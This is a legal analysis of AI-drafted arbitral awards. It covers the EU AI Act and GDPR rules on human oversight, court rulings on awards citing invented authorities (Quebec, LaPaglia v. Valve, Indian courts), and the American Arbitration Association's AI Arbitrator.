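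The Commission's draft also counts arbitration institutions as dispute resolution bodies. Sixteen organisations, including the International Chamber of Commerce and the American Arbitration Association's international arm, objected to this in a joint letter published by the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026). They argued that institutions administer cases and tribunals decide them, and asked the Commission to apply the high-risk duties to AI used by or for the tribunal in deciding, not to an institution's administrative software. The distinction is fair, but it would not exempt an institution that supplies a tool for drafting awards, because that tool helps the tribunal decide.

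The EU AI Act also covers users outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission did not explain whether use inside the EU depends on where the arbitrators live, the seat of the arbitration, a party's location or the place where the winner might collect.

### Human oversight, explanations and the delayed timetable

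Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Deployers, the people and organisations that use the system professionally, must give this task to someone with suitable training and authority. The article does not require the overseer to decide the case afresh. A recital, which is an explanatory passage in the preamble, states that final decision-making must remain "a human-driven activity", but it refers to judges and creates no duty. The Act does not list AI arbitrators among the practices it bans.

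Article 86 gives an affected person the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Ana could ask her arbitrator whether the AI had proposed the €20,000. His answer might help her prove that he had delegated the decision, but he might cite the secrecy of his deliberations. Article 86 also sets no deadline for a reply.

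These rights will take effect later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It was published nine days before the duties were due to start. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. By that October, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

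The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Annex III refers back to those postponed rules, which weakens the argument that it already identifies the high-risk systems. Ana therefore probably has no right to an explanation under the AI Act yet.

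She may not get an explanation in December 2027 either. For most systems already in use before that date, the Act will apply to operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, placing one unit on the EU market before the date also exempts later units of the same type and model. Since the exemption covers the whole Act, it appears to remove the right to an explanation as well as the developer's duties. A company that launches an AI drafting tool in November 2027 could avoid both as long as the design stays essentially the same. Companies often replace a tool's underlying language model, so it could matter a great deal whether that counts as a significant change.

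### When the arbitrator becomes the provider

Most duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. Providers must manage risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the system complies. An arbitrator who uses a specialised arbitration tool is a deployer, with lighter duties. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, Ortolani warned that a tribunal could become the provider if it used a general-purpose chatbot to research and apply the law. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. According to EAPIL's *Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025), a post on the blog of an association of private international lawyers, a literal reading of the article leads to the same result.

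Arguably, the arbitrator has not changed the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the developer specifies, including in instructions and promotional material. If a company advertises its chatbot for legal analysis, an arbitrator who uses it to analyse a warranty is doing what the company suggested. This argument is weaker if the company's terms forbid using the chatbot to decide legal disputes. A court might also look for a narrower reading of the Act, because it would be strange to demand technical documentation from someone who has never seen the model's training data.

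Most arbitrators would face a modest penalty. Fines for breaching a provider's duties can reach €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, but the lower of the two is the limit for a small business. An arbitrator who counts as a small business and earns €200,000 a year could be fined at most €6,000. The parties have more reason to worry that a breach might endanger the award.

### A US award in a Belgian court

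In *AI in Arbitration*, Pabakhsh (2025), then a master's student at the University of Antwerp, imagines a Belgian and a German technology company that arbitrate in the United States, where the tribunal relies on an AI tool that does not comply with the Act. If the German company won in 2028 and asked a Belgian court to enforce the award, Pabakhsh thinks the Belgian company could resist on both procedural and public policy grounds. This assumes the tool is too new to qualify for the exemption for older systems.

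The procedural ground, Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, is weaker than he suggests. It lets a court refuse enforcement if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, if they had none on the point, from the law of the place of arbitration. The arbitration took place in New York, where the AI Act is not part of arbitration law. To use the Act on this ground, the Belgian company would therefore need a contract term or institutional rule that required compliance with it. An agreed limit on AI, or proof that the arbitrator had delegated his decision, would also help the company, but neither argument depends on the Act.

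Pabakhsh also relies on a Belgian rule about awards that lack proper reasons. But if the winner seeks enforcement under the Convention, a court can refuse only on the grounds in Article V, which do not include missing reasons. American arbitrators may often issue awards without reasons. If the AI had invented facts, like the fire inspection in Marta's case, the Belgian company would have a better argument under Article V(1)(b), but again the Act would add little to it.

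Public policy is the only ground on which a breach of the Act could by itself defeat an award. Pabakhsh connects this ground to the right to a fair hearing in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice has treated some EU legislation as fundamental enough to defeat an award, including competition law in *Eco Swiss* (1999). In *RFC Seraing* (2025), which involved a Belgian football club, it required courts in the EU to be able to check a Swiss-seated sports award against EU public policy. That ruling concerned arbitration that a sports body had imposed, whereas the two technology companies chose theirs.

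The Belgian company would argue that the AI Act resembles competition law because its high-risk rules protect the right to a fair trial. The German company would reply that most of the Act's duties concern product safety and documentation, and that a missing compliance certificate does not make a hearing unfair. It would add that refusal punishes the winner for a fault of the tribunal or the software company. These replies seem enough to defeat an objection based only on paperwork. The objection would have a fair chance if the AI's role was hidden and nobody had judged the merits, because the breach would then have affected the hearing itself. Ortolani called refusal on this basis uncharted territory, and thought that in the gravest cases even the parties' consent might not cure the breach.

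Even if a Belgian court refused to enforce the award, the German company could try to collect from assets in the United States, where a court would have little reason to apply the AI Act. An award made in 2026 or most of 2027 would predate the high-risk duties, so the tribunal could not have breached them.

### Who is left out

The GDPR protects human beings, so companies generally have no rights under Article 22. If Ana had signed the building contract through a limited company, the same AI system could order the company to pay €20,000 and she could not demand a human review. Marta is in the same position if her ceiling firm is a company. Article 22 does not help the parties in most large commercial arbitrations, because they are companies.

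Companies have slightly more protection under the AI Act. A company can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems, and might be able to claim an explanation under Article 86, which does not limit an affected "person" to human beings. It would have to say that the decision harmed its fundamental rights, perhaps the right to a fair trial. But deployers have to tell only natural persons that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, so a company may not know that one was used in its case.

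Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act lets the losing party appeal on the ground that an award misread a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person contest an automated decision, but only with the organisation that made it, and a court asked to enforce that right examines whether the organisation followed data protection law. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) describe the AI Act as built on Europe's product safety rules, which helps explain its limits. Under those rules, an authority can fine a company for selling an unsafe machine, or take the machine off the market, without deciding what anyone owes an injured customer.

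The closest thing in EU law to an appeal is a right in consumer disputes. *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which member states must write into their own laws, requires dispute resolution bodies to tell the parties in advance if they use automated means to help reach a decision. Either side, including a company, can then ask for a review of the outcome by a person with the necessary expertise, independence and impartiality. Unlike Article 22, this right applies even if a human took part in the original decision. However, the reviewer comes from the same body, and the right covers only disputes between consumers and traders at bodies that the directive regulates, so Ana, who was refitting a café, could not use it.

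## Court rulings on awards written with AI

So far, few judges have ruled on an arbitrator's use of AI. In April 2026 a Quebec court cancelled an award that relied on invented authorities. According to *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, this was the first publicly reported ruling of its kind. A federal judge in California had dismissed an earlier challenge in December 2025 without deciding the AI question.

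### A care home's claim and five invented authorities

Centre de Santé Osman, which runs a care home for adults, signed agreements with a Montreal health agency in August 2019 but received its first resident only in July 2022. It wanted an estimated C$1,225,000 for the time in between because it had kept beds available. The agency, now part of Santé Québec, gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the agreements, Osman then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, sent one in August 2024.

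ARIHQ took the claim to arbitration before Michel Jeanniot, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten names. Santé Québec asked him to dismiss the claim as late. He heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed it a month later, so he never considered whether Osman was owed anything. Osman and ARIHQ applied to cancel the award in the first week of November, a few days before the three-month deadline.

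According to the Superior Court of Quebec, Jeanniot's own reasoning relied on five legal authorities that did not exist: an article he attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The reference numbers of the three court decisions belonged to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitration award did not exist. The only other cases he mentioned were in his summaries of each side's arguments.

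### Why the public policy argument failed

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the award violated public policy because the 90-day limit broke a rule in Quebec's Civil Code. The Code gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different period.

Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the argument for two reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada has told judges applying this ground to examine an award's result and not its reasoning, so misreading even a mandatory rule is not enough to annul an award unless the result conflicts with a fundamental principle. Sheehan also doubted that the rule applied, because the clause required Osman to give notice of a claim and did not limit its time to sue. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract.

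That construction case gives real support to the conclusion Jeanniot had defended with fake cases. Osman might have lost before a careful arbitrator too, but it might also have won, since another arbitrator had reportedly reached the opposite conclusion on the same issue.

### Why the procedure argument succeeded

Quebec courts can also cancel an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure. Santé Québec pointed out that the use of AI is not on the list of grounds for cancelling an award. Sheehan agreed, but held that the parties' chosen procedure included a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen.

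Sheehan relied partly on the purpose of written reasons. The Court of Appeal had observed in an earlier case that judges often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it on paper. An arbitrator who delegates the writing may therefore also delegate part of the decision. Sheehan also relied on the secrecy of deliberations, which is meant to ensure that an award reflects only the arbitrators' opinion. He accepted that arbitrators can use research assistants, clerks and translators, as long as they remain responsible for the text.

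Santé Québec objected that the court had no expert evidence that Jeanniot had used AI or that the authorities were fictitious. Sheehan thought such evidence unnecessary because the claimants had to show only that their account was more likely than not, and they had shown that each reference number led to a different case from the one cited. He concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his power to decide and given up his role of reviewing the outcome, because every authority behind the reasoning was invented.

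The evidence shows that software supplied the citations and that Jeanniot did not check them, but not that software decided the case. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot later told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself from his own view of the facts and the contract. He said he had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, without intending to change the reasoning, and had relied on the service in good faith. The judgment does not mention this account, so no court has tested it.

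If the arbitrator decided first and added the citations afterwards, "delegation" is the wrong word for what he did, but the award might have been set aside anyway. Under Sheehan's test, the court first decides whether there was a significant breach of the agreed procedure, then weighs the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings, and how far it affected the award. A formal error that harmed nobody and could not have changed the outcome is not enough. The invented authorities were central here, and Sheehan thought a party could reasonably believe that a proper review of the case law would have made the arbitrator reconsider. An arbitrator who adds unread citations after deciding has also skipped that review.

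The ruling's weakest part is how it treats the effect on the award. Sheehan could not review the merits, so he asked what a party might reasonably believe, not whether an arbitrator who had read the real cases would have upheld the 90-day limit. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a blog post on the case, notes that the Quebec provision closely follows Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention and the matching part of the Model Law, so the ruling could influence courts in many countries. But some courts applying the Convention make the objecting party prove that the outcome would have been different. In such a court, Santé Québec could have cited the construction case and argued that Osman would have lost anyway.

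Some of Sheehan's general remarks about AI are also unreliable, though the ruling does not depend on them. He wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which is a poor description of a language model. He also wrote that information given to an AI tool enters its database and may appear in answers to other users, but whether that can happen depends on the service and its terms.

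### What the Quebec ruling leaves open

Sheehan limited the ruling in its last paragraphs. An award is not invalid merely because it contains a wrong reference or because the arbitrator drafted it with AI. The same test could lead to a different result if the arbitrator had used AI very little, or only on a minor point.

He also left open what should happen when a court has wider powers. He suggested that a judge hearing an appeal might uphold a decision that contained no error, despite the procedural breach. In the version where Marta's arbitrator relied on an invented appeal court decision, a judge hearing an appeal could confirm the award if real cases supported the same result. A judge who applied Sheehan's test might instead cancel it without deciding who was right.

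Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Osman can therefore argue its claim again, but the new arbitrator could dismiss it for the same reason, citing real authorities. Commentaries published in the following months mention no appeal.

The claimants had complained that they were unable to present their case, but dropped the point at the hearing, so the ruling gives no guidance on whether an arbitrator who relies on an invented authority denies the parties a chance to respond. In England, that could be the main argument. According to Mayer Brown, a tribunal that introduces a fake authority without inviting comment may breach its duty of fairness. The firm compares this with *P v D* (2019), in which the High Court set aside an award because a finding had never been put to the relevant witness. The losing party would still have to show that the tribunal might well have decided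 differently.

English law is much less helpful if the other side cited the fake authority, because its bar on late objections also covers irregularities that a party could have discovered with reasonable diligence. Checking a citation takes minutes, so a lawyer who doesn't check the opponent's cases may leave the client with no remedy.

The firm suggests that a French court could annul an award if AI had in effect replaced the arbitrator. It cites the rule that arbitrators must be natural persons, but that rule does not cover the international awards the firm is discussing.

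### A $3,266 claim against Valve

The American case began in October 2023, when John LaPaglia, a customer of Valve Corporation's online game store Steam, filed a claim with the American Arbitration Association, alleging that Valve's breaches of competition law had made him overpay by an estimated $3,266.72. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024. The last brief arrived on 23 December, and on 7 January 2025 Saydah issued a 29-page award that rejected every claim.

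LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award. His lawyer's *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) alleged that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to the petition, Saydah told the parties during breaks that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands, and that he had used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club. Saydah's speed proves little, because someone reading 40 pages an hour could finish the hearing transcript of about 2,000 pages in 50 hours, and he had 15 days.

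The contents of the award are better evidence. The award included statements about the games industry that cited no source and that, according to the petition, nobody had presented at the hearing. One was that Roblox had succeeded with "more mature content like horror elements". The petition called this untrue, describing Roblox as a children's game with no horror elements, but Roblox hosts user-made games, and some of the popular ones are horror games.

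Another statement in the award was that Sony and Microsoft had become partners in cloud gaming "just last year". The two companies announced that partnership in May 2019, so the statement was more than five years out of date. A language model trained on old articles could produce such a sentence, but so could a person copying from an old article.

A law clerk on LaPaglia's side also pasted the Roblox paragraph into ChatGPT and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. The chatbot replied that awkward phrasing, repetition and incoherence suggested AI. This is very weak evidence, because ChatGPT had no access to anything Saydah might have typed. It had only the style to go on, and people in a hurry also write awkward, repetitive prose.

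### The grounds LaPaglia pleaded, and Valve's answer

LaPaglia had two other grounds for challenging the award that did not depend on AI, and they look stronger. His contract with Valve required individual arbitration, barred combining claims without everyone's consent, and left any dispute about group arbitration to a court. The arbitrator, Saydah, combined the claims anyway. Under *Oxford Health*, courts let an award stand even if the arbitrator misread the contract, but LaPaglia could reply that his contract left this question to a court.

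He also argued that Saydah had refused to hear important evidence, which is a ground for vacating an award under the Federal Arbitration Act. Saydah had ordered Valve to produce an expert report on its market share but later did not admit it. Valve's own expert put the share at 22 to 23 percent, and Saydah found that it did not exceed 50 percent, the level at which American courts may infer monopoly power.

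He argued that Saydah had exceeded his powers by using AI, because the contract promised a neutral arbitrator who would give a written decision with reasons. He cited the award's unsupported statements about Roblox and Sony only to show that AI had written it. He could also have argued that he had no chance to answer those statements, as Marta could about the invented fire inspection. That argument would not have required proof that Saydah used ChatGPT, but he would still have had to show that such marginal facts affected the result.

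Valve replied that the clerk's question to ChatGPT was LaPaglia's only supposed evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a legal blog, quotes the passage. In its reply, Valve did not address the unsupported statements in the award. It did point out that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration, for filing a brief with citations that AI had fabricated, and that the petition attributed to an 1853 Virginia case a quotation that the case does not contain. According to the post, the words come from a note printed with the case in an old volume of reports. According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Valve also argued that odd style and factual slips occur in human writing and do not meet the Act's tests.

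### Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction

In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California did not consider any of this. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro held on 9 December that she had no power to hear the case. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts jurisdiction over a challenge to an award. The challenge must raise a question of federal law, or the parties must come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake.

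LaPaglia's arbitration claim was based on federal competition law, but that did not give the federal court jurisdiction over his application to cancel the award. Since *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), federal courts deciding whether they have jurisdiction can consider only the application itself, not the underlying dispute. His application raised questions about a contract and about evidence, which do not depend on federal law.

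The amount at stake was too small because the award gave LaPaglia nothing. He argued that a new hearing could bring him more than $75,000 in legal fees, but he gave no estimate. Valve estimated them at $65,200, and his damages, even if tripled, came to at most $9,800.16. The judge held that, in any case, she could not count what he might win in a new arbitration.

This reasoning affects most consumers who lose an arbitration. A customer who claimed a few thousand dollars and received nothing can rarely go to federal court, however the arbitrator reached the decision. State courts remain open, but Valve had already asked one in Washington to confirm the award in February 2025, and reported that the court did so on 30 June. The federal dismissal came eleven months after the award, so a new challenge elsewhere would probably have been too late. Law360's list of its coverage, *Lapaglia v. Valve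 Corporation*, shows nothing after the dismissal. The case leaves undecided whether an American arbitrator who lets AI write an award exceeds his powers.

### Impostors, assistants and spreadsheets

LaPaglia's lawyer cited *Move v. Citigroup* (2016). Move, which runs property websites, had lost an arbitration over Citigroup's management of its investments. More than four years later, it learned that the chairman of the three-member panel had lied about being a lawyer. A federal appeals court cancelled the award because Move had not had a fair hearing. The court did not require proof that the chairman had influenced the other two arbitrators, because there was "simply no way to determine" whether he had.

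If courts applied the same approach to AI, a losing party who proved that an AI system had taken part in the decision would not need to prove that it changed the result. But the impostor in *Move* had a vote and had deceived the parties about who he was. Saydah was who he claimed to be, and any software he may have used had no vote. Nobody disputed the deception in *Move*, but LaPaglia would first have had to prove that AI was involved.

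*Move* may be more useful on timing. The appeals court let the company challenge the award long after the three-month deadline because the company could not reasonably have discovered the lie earlier. A losing party who learns years later that the arbitrator never read the AI's draft could make the same argument.

In 2014 three arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company. Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside, partly because it believed that Martin Valasek, the tribunal's assistant, had written much of them. He had billed more hours than any of the arbitrators, and a linguist hired by Russia attributed about 70 percent of the main sections to him. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the objection in 2020. It held that arbitrators can adopt an assistant's draft as long as they make the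 decision and take responsibility for it, and the Dutch Supreme Court agreed in 2021.

An arbitrator who reads an AI draft critically before adopting it could rely on Yukos, but one who signs it unread could not, because he has adopted the text without making the decision. The old American note that LaPaglia's lawyer misattributed describes a similar case. A court set aside an award after the arbitrators had asked other people to examine a set of accounts and accepted their conclusions without looking at the documents.

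In the Quebec case, Santé Québec cited two Canadian immigration decisions, *Haghshenas* (2023) and *Pjetracaj* (2025). Both applicants had complained that an officer used Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel, to process their files. The Federal Court rejected both complaints because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision. Sheehan found that the two rulings did not help Santé Québec. According to the immigration department, Chinook contains no AI, assesses nothing, and only displays information from the department's case system in a more convenient form.

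The department's description came from its own press release, so it is not neutral evidence. But the cases show that a decision-maker can defeat an allegation of delegation by proving what the tool does and who decided. Santé Québec had no such proof for Jeanniot's award and could only argue that the claimants had not proved enough.

### Invented cases in Indian courts

The Indian Supreme Court has been stricter than the Quebec court, though in cases about judges and public tribunals. In *Gummadi Usha Rani*, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh dismissed an objection in August 2025, citing four judgments that did not exist. The state's High Court recognised them as AI-generated, warned trial courts to be careful, and upheld the decision on its merits. This is roughly the outcome Sheehan thought possible on appeal.

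The Supreme Court of India took up the case in early 2026 and stopped the trial court from acting on the report at the centre of the dispute. The judges said that reliance on fake judgments "would be a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow", according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing "AI-Generated Fake Judgments", Terms It Misconduct*. It is unclear who introduced the fake judgments. The High Court addressed its warning, quoted by Verdictum (2026), to trial courts that use AI in their judgments, but *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reported that a litigant had cited them. A judge who asked a chatbot for supporting cases would be more at fault than one who carelessly accepted a litigant's citations.

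The Supreme Court of India went further on 2 July 2026 in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had let a bank's case against a company proceed, and an appeal tribunal had agreed. RawLaw's *Supreme Court Sets Aside NCLT and NCLAT Orders* explains that some of the judgments cited did not exist and others were real cases with fabricated paragraphs. The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited them. The Supreme Court set aside both decisions to protect the integrity of adjudication, and Telangana Today's *Supreme Court sets aside NCLT orders* (2026) reported that it declared "zero tolerance" for such material.

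The appeal tribunal also had a reason that did not depend on any fake case. The company had guaranteed a debt, and a clause expressly preserved the guarantee if the company merged. A Quebec judge would have had to consider how much the fake cases mattered beside that clause. According to Vajiram and Ravi's *AI Hallucinated Judgments*, a summary by an exam-coaching firm, the Indian judges held that even "an iota" of fake material is enough to set a decision aside. SCC Online's *Reliance on AI-Generated Fake Precedents Vitiates Adjudication* similarly describes the whole process as tainted.

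The Indian approach is easier to apply and gives decision-makers a strong reason to check. But if an Indian court extended it to arbitration, a contractor who had won with a sound defence could have to pay for a second arbitration because the arbitrator had added one bad reference to an otherwise careful award. In a $90,000 dispute like Marta's, that could use up much of what the contractor had saved by winning. The Quebec test avoids this, but it requires judges to guess, without deciding the case themselves, how a different arbitrator would have reasoned.

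Another Indian case shows how hard it can be to prove AI use when the cited cases are real. An airline appealed against a judgment in favour of a tour operator that had booked 640 tickets and claimed lost profits. According to the Delhi High Court (2026), the airline alleged that the trial judge had used AI, because the judgment cited real cases for legal propositions they did not contain. The High Court thought the drafting gave that impression. But Informist's *Delhi HC says district judge prima facie used AI in order* reports that the judges would not reach a firm conclusion without further examination, and sent for the trial court's file. Checking these citations meant reading each case and comparing it with the judgment, whereas the claimants in Quebec needed only to look up the reference numbers.

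### Why most AI-drafted awards never reach a judge

The known cases started with mistakes that a reader could see. If an arbitrator had AI write the whole decision, checked that every cited case exists and signed without considering the merits, he would have delegated far more than Jeanniot admitted to, but his award would look normal. Jeffrey Hamera, a lawyer at Duane Morris, told Law360 that the Quebec arbitrator had not followed current practice on checking citations, and called the case "kind of an anomaly".

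Suppose 1,000 arbitrators sign AI drafts without considering the merits, and 20 of the drafts cite an invented case. If half the losing parties in those 20 disputes check the citations, and half of those who check can afford to go to court, judges will see five challenges. The other 995 awards involve the same delegation. If better software reduces the number of drafts with invented cases to four, judges will see about one challenge, even though arbitrators are delegating just as much.

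Courts can also make the opposite error and set aside an award that a person decided. If Jeanniot's account is true, he decided the case himself, and a court set aside his award because of a tool he used at the end. Fake citations are good evidence of carelessness, but they don't reliably show who made the decision.

The overall success rate of challenges cannot correct for this, because it also covers only cases that reach a judge. That rate is low. England's Commercial Court received more than 100 applications under section 68 between 2015 and 2017, and only one succeeded, according to the court's own figures. In Switzerland, lawyers who track challenges to international awards have put the success rate at about 7 percent over several decades. These figures mostly predate generative AI. Practitioners interviewed for Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) linked AI to an increase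 in challenges, but this does not necessarily mean that more will succeed.

A losing party can look for other evidence, such as fee notes, which helped Russia in the Yukos case. An arbitrator who billed three hours for a dispute with 2,000 pages of transcript could hardly claim to have read the transcript. Facts that appear nowhere in the file are another sign, and they give the losing party an argument whether or not AI invented them. Asking another AI system to judge the style of an award is much less useful, as LaPaglia's evidence shows.

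Better evidence would have to come from the arbitrator. Mayer Brown advises parties to agree on rules for AI at the start of each dispute, because the technology changes too fast to settle them in the original contract. It also advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they used AI. A careful arbitrator could use that record to defend his award, much as the Canadian immigration department defended Chinook. But an arbitrator who was careless has little reason to keep one, unless the institution supplies software that automatically records which documents he opened and what he changed in the draft.

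## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution (together the AAA-ICDR), opened the AI Arbitrator, a system that drafts complete awards for human arbitrators to sign. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes it as the first such tool from a major arbitration institution. The association maintains that a person still decides every case. A court would need to know what that person did between receiving the draft and signing it to test this claim, and the parties cannot see that.

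### From filing to award

The association started its AI arbitrator on two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. This excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable. Such disputes are a small part of its work. In the podcast transcript *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, chief operating officer Frank Rossi said the association handles thousands of construction cases a year, of which hundreds are documents-only.

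Suppose the American Arbitration Association accepts Marta's $90,000 claim, although it has aimed the system at low-value disputes. Under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), Marta files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, she gets her money back and the case goes to ordinary arbitration under whichever of the association's rules apply. If it agrees, she has ten business days to file her evidence and arguments, the contractor has ten to answer, and she has ten more to reply.

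The system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and prompts that side to check the summary. It then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and both sides can comment. It also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster, after what the law firm Dechert describes as an automated check for conflicts of interest. A party can object to the arbitrator for bias or lack of diligence, and the association will then appoint a replacement.

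According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, a human arbitrator first reviews and edits the system's summary of the key issues. The system then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback. Finally, the system drafts an award with brief reasons, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Once the award is issued, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typing or arithmetical errors.

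The association has tightened its consent requirements since the launch. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the timetable began once the respondent had replied or the ten-day reply period had ended, which left it unclear whether silence counted as agreement. The February 2026 version requires the respondent to agree first. The filing software also used to select a binding award by default, although the parties can choose an advisory one. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, users must now choose. Clear consent matters because it is the association's main defence if a losing party complains that the arbitrator exceeded his powers by using AI.

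The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards and on examples labelled by experts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), which gives no accuracy figure.

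Past awards show what arbitrators usually decide, but those decisions may be wrong, since courts almost never check the merits. If arbitrators tended to read payment clauses in favour of main contractors, the system could learn to do the same. The experts' labels may have corrected some of this. If they didn't, Marta would have little recourse. According to an article from Best Lawyers, the narrow grounds for overturning an award seem poorly suited to challenging the model used to reach it.

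### Projected savings and the wait for a first award

In October 2025, before the system opened, the American Arbitration Association reported 20 to 25 percent faster decisions and cost savings of at least 35 percent, figures that its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed to "early testing". The product page now attributes the same figures to "early results", and elsewhere puts the cost saving at 35 to 45 percent. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The original figures therefore could not have come from binding cases, and the association does not appear to have replaced them with figures from such cases.

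Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association expected a typical low-value case to take 30 to 45 days with its AI arbitrator, instead of 60 to 75. That reduction of 40 to 50 percent would be about twice the improvement seen in testing, which would shorten the same cases to 45 to 60 days.

The shorter estimate looks optimistic under the AAA's own timetable. If both sides use all their time, the contractor's response, Marta's submission, the contractor's submission and her reply take eight weeks. The parties then comment on the summaries, and the arbitrator has another week, so the case would take more than 63 days, about as long as an ordinary one. The software brings later deadlines forward when a party finishes early, so quick parties could get an award much sooner. Faster drafting alone cannot save much time, because most of the timetable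 is time allowed for the parties to act.

Rossi said at the launch that he didn't know whether anybody wanted the first award. The July release notes mention emails sent after a final award, but those could concern advisory cases or tests. A court challenge requires a binding award. The association administered the arbitration in LaPaglia's case against Valve, but that case concerned a human arbitrator's alleged private use of ChatGPT.

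The association promised to add other industries and larger claims during 2026. It would not have to rewrite its rules, which apply to any two-party dispute on the platform. In July the platform still accepted only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California, a restriction the release notes do not explain. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that California's Senate had approved a bill in January to stop arbitrators delegating decisions to generative AI, and that the Assembly had yet to vote. An arbitrator who truly reviewed the AI's draft might comply with such a law. David Horton, the law professor whose views on state law Evans cites, told the outlet that a categorical state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

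In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding decision based on its own documents, using the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. Marta and the contractor could each run it before deciding whether to opt in. If both did, and each agreed only after a favourable result, the AI arbitrator would tend to receive cases in which both sides' papers look convincing, which are harder than the simple disputes the association designed it for.

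There is little to compare the system with. According to Bloomberg Government, JAMS offers AI transcription and has issued guidelines only for cases about AI systems. Akin Gump planned to report again once it had more reliable data on how people perceived the quality of awards. Even a supporter of the project wrote in the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* that he did not know whether AI could yet decide any type of arbitral dispute, and that the only way to find out was to try.

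### Who can catch a mistake

AAA-ICDR calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". If the summary of Marta's case gives the wrong date for the end of the extra work, she can correct it before anyone decides the case. Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive at the time, argued in the podcast that people accept losing more readily when they feel understood, and that courts handle too many cases to offer this kind of check.

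However, the check covers only what the parties submitted. In the version of Marta's case where the AI misread the clause, the summary could state her argument perfectly. The AI would make its error later, in an analysis she never sees, when it counted the thirty days from the start of the work.

Marta has better protection against invented material. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), a note on the system's safeguards, explains that the system analyses only the materials submitted in each case. The rules also limit the system and the human arbitrator to the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. If the award relied on a fire inspection that neither side had mentioned, she could show a breach of the agreed procedure by comparing the award with the file. She could try the same argument about an appeal court decision that nobody had cited,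 although the limit doesn't clearly cover legal sources.

If the contractor's lawyer cited a fake case in the submissions, the system might rely on it. Marta would need to notice it and object in her reply. She couldn't count on a court to correct it later, because Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

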